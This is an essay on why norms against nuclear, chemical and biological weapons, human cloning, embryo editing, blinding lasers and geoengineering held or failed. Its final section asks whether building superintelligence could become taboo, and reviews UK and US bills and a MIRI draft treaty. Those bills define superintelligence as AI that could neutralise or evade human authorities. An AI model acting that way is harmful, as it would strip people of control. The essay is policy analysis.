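### A taboo that Washington opposed

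The United States tried hard to make nuclear weapons ordinary, and it would probably have succeeded if norms merely served the strong. It relied on these weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". For the next five years, Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the distinction between small nuclear weapons and conventional ones was false.

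Diplomats at the United Nations had already begun to draw that distinction. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1948 another UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. An American official had drafted the language it was based on, and Dulles later had to argue that small nuclear weapons did not fall under that definition.

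Most of the public began to object to nuclear weapons only after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 and 1955, which spread radioactive fallout around the world. By 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products and animal bones. Scientists, churches, students and housewives formed a mass movement in North America, Western Europe and Japan. They talked about radiation as well as blast, which made the bomb seem less like a large explosive and more like poison. American officials had feared this comparison since 1945, when they tried to play down reports from Japan of radiation sickness.

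Dulles lost the argument. By the mid-1950s, polls had begun to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of the American public opposed their policy. From 1961 the non-aligned countries, many of them newly independent, used their majority in the General Assembly to pass resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity. Tannenwald points out that non-nuclear states had the greatest interest in the taboo, since a norm was their only protection against nuclear attack. The United States voted against the resolutions, but later accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use by agreeing to respect a nuclear-free zone in Latin America.

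Realists can reply that another great power, the Soviet Union, wanted the taboo because it would have gained from a war without nuclear weapons. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council organised a petition against the bomb that 500 million people signed. Tannenwald accepts that Soviet interests helped the taboo form, but thinks American leaders could have dismissed it as propaganda if nobody else had supported it. Her argument is convincing for the later 1950s, when those leaders were worried about opinion among their own voters and allies.

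Campaigners for a nuclear taboo also had an advantage that most norm entrepreneurs lack, because every crisis that passed without a nuclear attack gave them a precedent, even if leaders had held back for other reasons. Luck mattered too. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

### A ban on a weapon that did not exist

The chemical weapons taboo began at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells, and Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it would matter. The ban applied only to wars among the governments that had accepted it.

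The prohibition on poison gas failed in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders instead of shells, and both sides went on to use gas on a large scale, killing roughly 90,000 soldiers. The Germans argued that gas was no crueller than tearing men apart with artillery.

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, traced the chemical weapons taboo using genealogy, a method that shows how a moral rule that now seems natural grew out of accidents and struggles for power. After the First World War, American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the officials responsible for gas warfare wanted to keep their departments. Both groups greatly exaggerated what gas could do, and frightened people so much that they demanded a ban.

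At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, instead pushed through a ban on any first use. The delegates agreed partly because they thought they were only restating the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

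Price argues that the contingent early ban marked gas as different from other new weapons. Although armies had broken the ban on an enormous scale, it still let diplomats present each later prohibition as restoring an old rule. Generals who wanted gas then had to argue for an exception, unlike those who wanted more bombers.

An early ban does not create a taboo by itself. At the same conference in 1899, governments also agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, yet bombing from the air became an ordinary part of war. A realist would say that air power was too useful to give up. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, offers another reason, that the norm against chemical weapons builds on an older taboo against poison. Military manuals had long treated poisoning as criminal and treacherous. The older taboo helps explain why people revived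 the ban on gas after 1918, although it did not prevent the use of gas in 1915. Price's sequence of accidents and Moon's older taboo probably both contributed.

The Geneva Protocol allowed governments to keep making gas, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered vast numbers of people in gas chambers. But the main European armies did not use it against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Historians usually attribute this to threats of retaliation, abhorrence of gas, and armies' lack of preparation to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of preparation was itself partly due to legal and moral opposition, which kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

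The war in the Pacific is the best evidence that fear of retaliation was not the only reason the United States did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald write that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. President Roosevelt had publicly called such weapons inhumane and promised not to use them first. Under another president, American forces might have used gas.

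For decades governments treated the chemical weapons taboo mainly as a rule among "civilised" countries. Italian officials said that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as a civilised country. When Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, other governments reacted mildly. But Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war with Iran, and even then its leaders endorsed the general rule and claimed an exception for defending their territory. In the BackStory radio interview *Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that people who used chemical weapons but refused to admit it helped to mark the use of these weapons as aberrant.

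The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and provides for inspections. Price regards it as a response to Iraq's attacks. The end of the Cold War also made the treaty easier to conclude, since the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

### Fear, uselessness or habit

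Deterrence, the obvious rival explanation, accounts well for why the superpowers did not attack each other with nuclear weapons after the late 1950s. It does not explain why nuclear-armed states held back against opponents that could not respond in kind, as Britain did in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. It also does not explain why France held back from using gas in its war in Algeria.

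Another possible explanation is that the weapons are rarely worth using. Gas drifts with the wind, and well-equipped soldiers can protect themselves from it. Price and Tannenwald answer that military experts have often assessed gas favourably. But the explanation does fit the known breaches, because many of the victims in Ethiopia and Kurdistan had no masks. Fear of retaliation also fits, because many had no gas of their own, and so does the idea that the rule did not protect "uncivilised" peoples. These cases therefore do not distinguish between the three explanations. For nuclear weapons, judgements about usefulness were linked to attitudes towards use. Tannenwald found that officers who favoured using the bomb in Korea tended to see many suitable targets there, while those who opposed it tended to see few.

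T. V. Paul argued in a 2009 book that nuclear restraint is a "tradition of non-use", which is weaker than a taboo. Leaders who follow a tradition hold back out of habit and because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent, even if they don't believe that nuclear use is wrong. Judging by Tannenwald's own evidence, "tradition" describes Eisenhower and Nixon better than her term, "taboo", though "taboo" fits McNamara.

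The two ideas also imply different outcomes after a nuclear attack. A tradition depends on precedent, so one violation could end it. If the norm is a taboo, people would be revolted by the violation and try to restore the norm. Tannenwald expects the nuclear taboo to survive some violations, particularly by terrorists or a state that others already condemn. But she concedes that it is more fragile than the incest taboo, because the community of states is small and a nuclear attack would be impossible to hide.

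Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, think that the contrast between rational and moral restraint hides several causes. They use the example of small, accurate nuclear weapons, which governments are now developing. In one estimate they cite, an American attack on China's missile silos with existing long-range missiles would kill three to four million people, while one with precise, low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. They warn that even such a weapon would cause great destruction in a city.

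| Cause of restraint | Why leaders hold back | Likely effect of small, accurate weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | They fear the damage that retaliation would do | Use becomes more likely, because the expected damage is smaller |
| Credibility | They believe that the other side really would retaliate | Restraint continues, because threats are easier to believe |
| Taboo | They think any nuclear use is wrong | Restraint continues |
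| Protection of civilians | They think it wrong to kill civilians indiscriminately | Use becomes more likely, if leaders expect few civilian deaths |
| Contestation | Opponents of nuclear use have won the argument over which norms apply | It depends on who wins the next argument |

The neutron bomb, designed to kill with radiation while causing less blast, was an early test of these explanations. Its supporters could claim it would spare more of the surrounding area than existing warheads. Protesters opposed it in 1977–78 because it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Carter decided not to deploy it. The protesters' reason suggests that they were defending the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, as a taboo would require, and not only trying to protect civilians. They still had to win a public argument, which supports Goddard and Larkin's emphasis on contestation.

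### What the American public would accept

Survey experiments are the strongest evidence against a deeply held taboo, at least among ordinary Americans. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave people an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on the group.

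When the two strikes were equally likely to work, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. This rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. People who cared only about the result should have had no preference between equally effective strikes, so the first figure shows an aversion to nuclear weapons. But many respondents gave up this aversion when the nuclear strike was more likely to work, which a taboo should have prevented.

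Sagan and Valentino tested a harder choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacked an American warship and the United States invaded, but the invasion stalled. Respondents could continue the invasion, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or try to force Iran to surrender by bombing a city.

| Attack on the city | Expected civilian deaths | Share preferring it to continuing the invasion |
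|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56 per cent |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48 per cent |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67 per cent |

The 11-point gap between the two attacks that would kill 100,000 people roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Concern for civilians was also limited, since support fell by only 8 points when the number of deaths rose twentyfold. About 60 per cent said they would approve of either nuclear attack if the president ordered it. Later surveys in Britain, France and Israel found a similar willingness to support nuclear strikes.

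Other researchers have disputed how far these results go. Goddard and Larkin describe a study in which Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with variations and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained American opinion. In other studies, support for nuclear use fell when people learned about its disadvantages. Russian respondents to another survey opposed even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which is hard to explain by concern for casualties.

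The surveys count against Tannenwald's claim that public opinion did much to restrain Eisenhower and Nixon. They count less against her claim about officials such as McNamara, who thought nuclear use was wrong whatever the public thought. Survey respondents also don't experience the debate that would surround a real decision, including warnings from worried allies like Attlee and demonstrations outside the White House. Americans' approval of the 1945 bombings fell from about 86 per cent that year to just over half in 1994, but it is easier to disapprove of an old attack than to give up a new one that might save American soldiers.

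### Whether a breach disproves a taboo

Constructivists argue that a violator's excuses and other people's reactions can show that a norm has survived a breach. This reasoning could be used to avoid ever admitting that a norm has failed. It is a fair test only if some reactions would count against the taboo, such as a government openly defending its use of gas, others not caring, or more governments using gas too.

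In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people. Two months later, Price (2013) argued in *taboo or not taboo 2* that the reaction was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in Syria's civil war denied using gas. No country had been considering intervention over the 100,000 people already killed by other weapons, but the United States now threatened to attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price contrasted this with the tepid response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s.

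He now looks too hopeful, because Syria gave up the stocks it had declared but went on using chemical weapons, including sarin that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the government. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase, and in 2018 it struck again with Britain and France after another chemical attack. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

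Syria and Russia disputed who had used gas rather than claiming that its use was acceptable, which suggests that they expected other governments to condemn it. But denial and Russia's support were enough to let Syria continue for years. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia also denied. The taboo still influences what governments are willing to admit, but it has been much less reliable at stopping a government that thinks it is fighting for survival.

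Some commentators objected in 2013 that the world was making a fuss about gas in Syria while bullets and ordinary bombs killed far more people there. Price replied that critics would have to show that governments would have done more about the other killing if they had ignored the gas, and he saw no evidence of this. Tannenwald makes the related point that a taboo on one weapon can make others look more acceptable. In the Gulf War, American leaders ruled out nuclear weapons but destroyed Iraq's power and water systems, indirectly causing many civilian deaths.

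Unlike chemical weapons, nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, though states have threatened to use them. Vladimir Putin has done so repeatedly since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which its official doctrine allows nuclear use. These threats weaken the taboo if they accustom people to the idea of nuclear use, and they would be pointless if everyone thought Russia could never carry them out. But Putin justifies them by the need to protect Russia's existence and sovereignty, and so presents nuclear use as an exception. In November 2022 the G20, which includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

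Russia's nuclear restraint in Ukraine is only modest evidence of a taboo, because deterrence, the weapons' limited military usefulness and Paul's tradition of non-use would all have predicted it too. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not retaliate in kind, but its American allies warned Russia of catastrophic consequences. A few nuclear strikes might also have achieved little against dispersed troops, and Russia might have lost the support of China and India.

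### The conditions behind the two taboos

The table compares the conditions under which the two taboos formed.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | | |
| A simple line | No nuclear explosion in war, however small | No gas in war, however mild |
| Known victims | People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Soldiers in the First World War |
| Widespread fear | Fallout and nuclear war | Gas attacks on cities |
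| Alternatives | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons |
| A link to identity | "Civilised" states do not use them | "Civilised" states do not use them |
| **Different** | | |
| A ban before first use | None | The Hague declaration of 1899 |
| Main early promoters | Protest movements, non-nuclear states and the Soviet Union | Governments at international conferences |
| Position of the United States | Opposed the taboo at first | Promoted a ban in 1921–22 |
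| Value to the great powers | Central to deterrence | Limited by the 1990s |
| Experience of breaches | None since 1945 | Several |
| What the norm forbids | Use | Use, production and possession |

Two successes cannot show which of these conditions are necessary, though failed rules help a little. The submarine rule of the 1930s was also clear and had known victims, but navies could not obey it and still use submarines effectively. Restraint seems easier when governments can achieve most of what they want another way. The differences between the two taboos suggest that an early legal ban is useful but not essential, since the nuclear taboo formed without one and against the wishes of the strongest state.

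The most important difference is that the chemical weapons norm forbids possession as well as use, while the nuclear taboo forbids only use. Nine states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some say publicly that they might use them first, because they think deterrence depends on it, so they are preparing to do something the taboo forbids. Tannenwald accepts that this keeps the taboo from being fully robust. A president with nuclear missiles on alert could break the taboo in minutes, whereas a government that has destroyed its chemical weapons would have to make new ones first, which would take time and which inspectors might notice.

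## Norms against developing a technology at all

A breach of a norm against developing a technology is harder to notice than a nuclear or gas attack. The work happens in laboratories, usually before it has harmed anyone, and may look like ordinary research. A scientist who grows anthrax could be developing a weapon or testing a vaccine. Campaigners for such a norm may also have no victims who can speak to ministers. But researchers need money, equipment and colleagues, so other people have a chance to stop them early.

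### Cloned and edited babies

Reproductive cloning means creating a child with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. It became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, and that November UNESCO's members declared the practice contrary to human dignity. National laws followed. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) traces one of them, a South African act of 2003, to the worries Dolly had caused. Governments at the UN failed to agree on a treaty because they were divided over cloning embryos for research, though not over cloning babies.

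Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. The norm against human cloning may be only part of the reason, since few people want a clone and cloning is difficult. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep got one lamb from 277 attempts. But Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty explains less than it used to.

Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo's DNA and then starting a pregnancy with it, so that the child can pass the change on. A European convention had forbidden this in 1997, but the question became urgent only after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou edited embryos that could not have become babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, report that *Nature* and *Science* rejected Huang's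 paper and that most Western scientists disapproved. An international summit met that December. Its organisers, who included members of the American, British and Chinese academies, however, accepted supervised laboratory research on embryos. They said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour.

Opposition to editing embryos in the laboratory soon faded, and within five years scientists had published more than ten papers on it. Opposition to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has weakened much less. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. This is probably because a pregnancy is easy to recognise, whereas experiments on embryos in a dish are hard to tell apart.

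The Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed that line in 2018 by editing the CCR5 gene in the hope of protecting children from HIV, which their father carried. Twin girls were born that year and a third child later. *Making sense of it all* records that the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first celebrated "a historical breakthrough" and then deleted the item as condemnation spread. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes near-universal denunciation, including by He Jiankui's own university. An open statement by 122 Chinese scientists called the experiment a major blow to the image of Chinese life sciences and unfair to honest colleagues.

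The newspaper's editors evidently had not expected anyone to object, so they had hardly internalized the norm. They dropped the story when they learned what others thought of it, as one would expect during a norm cascade. The 122 scientists may have been protecting their own reputations as much as the norm.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two embryologists who had worked on his embryo-editing experiment of practising medicine illegally. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to CGTN's *Chinese researcher gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene editing* (2019). The embryologists received lighter sentences, *Human genome editing* reports. Chinese ethical guidelines had prohibited such experiments since 2003 but, as Zou and colleagues explain, specified no charge or sentence for violations. China made implanting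 edited embryos a crime only in 2020, so the authorities punished a breach of the norm before they had a law designed for it.

Scientists enforced the norm less well before the births. A profession can exclude a violator only if colleagues who know about the violation speak up. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that it is still unclear how much support He Jiankui had from scientists who were in contact with him. According to the Associated Press, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months in advance and objected privately, but remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company.

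### A prohibition with a condition attached

The summit organisers had opposed heritable editing only for as long as it was unsafe or not widely accepted. Official bodies have since put more emphasis on that qualification. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". South Africa's research ethics council went further in May 2024 and adopted guidelines that set out a path to clinical trials. Critics at home and abroad said the council was permitting genetically modified babies, and the council repealed the guidelines in 2025. Thaldar and colleagues, who defend the guidelines, reply that the council had only prepared for a future possibility. They also cite a study of public deliberation in which South Africans broadly supported editing for health purposes, under conditions. If they are right,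 the norm against heritable editing may be stronger among specialists than among the public.

Companies have pushed harder for embryo editing since 2025. Three American start-ups were considering it that year, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban on regulators considering trials with edited embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). She argues that if the technology can be proven safe and can help people with inherited diseases, "it is unethical to not pursue this research".

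Tie accepts that safety must come first, so in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms she disputes how the norm applies. Some investors and enthusiasts also want smarter or stronger children, which challenges the norm's validity. Most scientists still think it is too early to edit embryos for pregnancies, NPR reports, and the American ban remains in place. But a prohibition that lasts "until it is safe" gives people a reason to spend money on proving the technology safe. The Statement on Superintelligence sets such a condition, unlike UNESCO's declaration against cloning.

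### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile them. Because vaccine makers also need dangerous germs, the treaty defines the offence by purpose and lets laboratories keep germs in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors to check those justifications.

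President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but then expanded its biological programme. From the mid-1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

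Soviet leaders lied about their biological weapons programme to their own public as well as to Washington, which suggests that they expected people to condemn it. If so, the norm led them to hide the programme but did not stop them from pursuing it. The norm against using biological weapons has a better record. No government is known to have used them on a large scale in war since Japan did so in China in the 1930s and 1940s. That may be because the weapons are hard to control. Non-use is also weak evidence that governments are not developing them, as the Soviet case shows.

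Prototypes of blinding lasers already existed when governments banned the weapons in 1995, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A Chinese company was advertising one, and the American army was developing another. People still often cite the ban as a case of stopping a weapon before it existed. The protocol forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't forbid developing them, so an army may legally build one and keep it.

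The ban on blinding lasers was possible partly because armies gave up little. They could keep lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these sometimes blind people by accident, and lasers that dazzle temporarily. They also had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch argued that deliberate blinding caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war had long prohibited. The Pentagon opposed a ban until shortly before the conference, then changed its policy and cancelled its most advanced project. American officials also had reason to fear that others would use such lasers against American pilots.

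### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Critics can say that nobody in these examples gave up anything valuable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has therefore looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases where people had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The table gives the estimates from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

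| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public opposition, strengthened by accidents |
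| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

These estimates are rough. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that forgoing nuclear power costs some places tens of billions of dollars a year. He also notes that it is unclear who could have collected the money, which is the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Vaccine companies might also have gained little from finishing a few weeks earlier.

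Only geoengineering faces something close to a norm against development. France built many nuclear power plants while Italy banned them, so any norm against nuclear power is national at most. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, are rare but not forbidden, and at least 60 were run between 1970 and 2018. Ethics boards also had good reason to hesitate over such trials for Covid-19. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), a history of the attempts to set them up, states that the risks to healthy volunteers "were not low".

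Before 2006, climate scientists treated publishing on geoengineering as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, wrote about it, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Korzekwa concludes from this that scientific communities have unusual influence while a technology is young, and that prestigious individuals have unusual influence within those communities. If so, a profession may abandon a taboo as quickly as it established it.

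Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. Between 2010 and early 2023, opponents stopped both attempts to test solar geoengineering in the stratosphere. Politicians became more hostile as scientists became more willing to study it. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023 and again in 2025, and Mexico announced a ban on experiments, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

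Korzekwa also found that social norms restrain people most when enforceable rules support them. Regulators are cautious partly because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something useful. A rationalist could explain their caution with this incentive alone.

### Which conditions matter most

| Case | Is the forbidden act easy to recognise? | Gain to whoever does it | Could colleagues exclude violators? | Older moral idea | Record |
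|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Yes, once a child is born | Small | Yes | Human dignity | No confirmed case |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes, at pregnancy | Small in 2018, possibly growing | Yes, but only after the births | Fear of eugenics | Three children, followed by prison sentences |
| Developing biological weapons | No | Doubtful to Washington, attractive to Moscow | No, since the state protected them | Horror of poison and disease | Large secret violation |
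| Using blinding lasers | Mostly | Small | No | Unnecessary suffering | No known large-scale use |
| Testing geoengineering outdoors | Yes, if large | Uncertain | Partly, through funding | Not interfering with nature | Very little testing |

All five norms, including the one the Soviet Union broke, draw on an older moral idea, so this cannot explain why some held and others did not. Such an idea probably helps a norm form quickly, because campaigners can link a new prohibition to something people already find repugnant.

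A small profession matters less to these norms than it first appears, since the ban on blinding laser weapons held without one. Exclusion from the profession deters scientists who need journals, grants and foreign colleagues, but the state employed Soviet biologists, and the embryo-editing companies have investors.

Whether a norm against developing a technology holds seems to depend most on how much a violator would gain. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) had nearly every other feature that might help sustain a prohibition. It was a recognisable act, few people could perform it, and religious leaders and prominent scientists condemned it. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund it in 1971. But many couples badly wanted children, and opposition weakened greatly after the first healthy baby was born in 1978. Undark reports that IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births by 2023.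 If embryo editing became safe and offered couples something that screening embryos could not, the norm against it might weaken too.

Realists would expect a government's decision to depend mostly on what it would gain from the technology, but governments do not always agree on what they would gain. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar knowledge of biology and both had nuclear weapons, yet they judged the usefulness of germ warfare differently. A norm can also limit the gain. Opponents of geoengineering have prevented experiments that might show whether it is safe, and governments will not deploy it without that evidence. A ban is therefore easier to keep if people adopt it before anyone knows how useful the technology would be.

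Other countries' ability to recognise a violation of a norm matters most once someone is tempted to break it. The Soviet Union could violate the biological weapons treaty for nearly two decades because a weapons laboratory looked like a drug factory from outside. Inspections might not have changed what Soviet generals wanted, but they would have made the weapons programme harder to hide.

These conclusions rest on a small and biased set of cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes researchers brainstorming cases of resistance and then choosing promising ones. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens or what causes it. Suppose that nine of ten successful bans had a small profession behind them, and so did 45 of 50 failed bans. Bans would then succeed one time in six with or without a small profession, but someone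 who studied only the successful ones might think it mattered.

People can also mistake a technology that nobody wanted for one that was resisted. AI Impacts' list of plausible cases of resistance, which its researchers have not yet investigated, includes airships, but there may simply have been little demand for them. Some apparent successes are undiscovered failures. In 1988, a researcher could reasonably have listed the ban on developing biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

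## Could building uncontrollable superintelligence become taboo?

Norms against developing a technology have held best when violators had little to gain. Many governments and investors expect to gain a great deal from superintelligence. But nobody has built it, so nobody knows how large those gains would be or whether developers could keep control of the system.

If building uncontrollable superintelligence became taboo, a company's directors would not weigh the likely profits against the dangers, because anyone who proposed building it would shock the rest of the board. A law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a taboo. The nuclear taboo formed although the nuclear powers never signed a treaty against using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons after signing it. But proposed laws show who is willing to publicly call for a prohibition and what they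 want it to cover.

### Bills, a draft treaty and polls

Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, using a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the parliamentarians who urged the prime minister to support the bill included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government refused but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

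The bill's second reading, when MPs would first debate it in full, was due on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls a debate planned for 19 November the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs probably did not debate the bill on 13 November. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This call may have more supporters because it demands less than a ban.

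The British bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, covers AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading "relevant human authorities". In the campaign's draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, these are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Under that draft, people who develop such a system could go to prison for life, and intending "to produce benefits of any kind" would be no defence. This resembles a taboo because a court deciding guilt would ignore benefits that an ordinary regulator would weigh.

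Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the US Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its counterpart in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bills would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any model whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Some violators could face 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

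Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that both American bills were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Sanders demanded the ban again on the Senate floor on 2 December. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto whatever the next Congress passes.

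The ban may also be turning into a party issue. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presents it as a cause of the Democratic left, and RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacks it as "AI Doomerism" meant to give the government control of AI. For building superintelligence to become taboo, people of all parties must find it repugnant. If opposing it becomes part of being a progressive, many conservatives may defend it for that reason, even though Steve Bannon has signed a call to prohibit it.

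The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced AI chip, outside monitored buildings.

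These limits work together. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore train a modest model in secret, but would need a long time to train one above the prohibited size.

| Proposal | Where the line lies | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
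| British bill | AI that could overpower or evade the country's authorities | Up to life in prison, in ControlAI's draft | No government support |
| Sanders–Casar bills | AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, with a pause from 10²⁵ operations | Up to 20 years in prison | In committee |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Sanctions, and disruption of projects if needed | Research proposal |

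Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Their ban, like the prohibition on heritable genome editing, would last only until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

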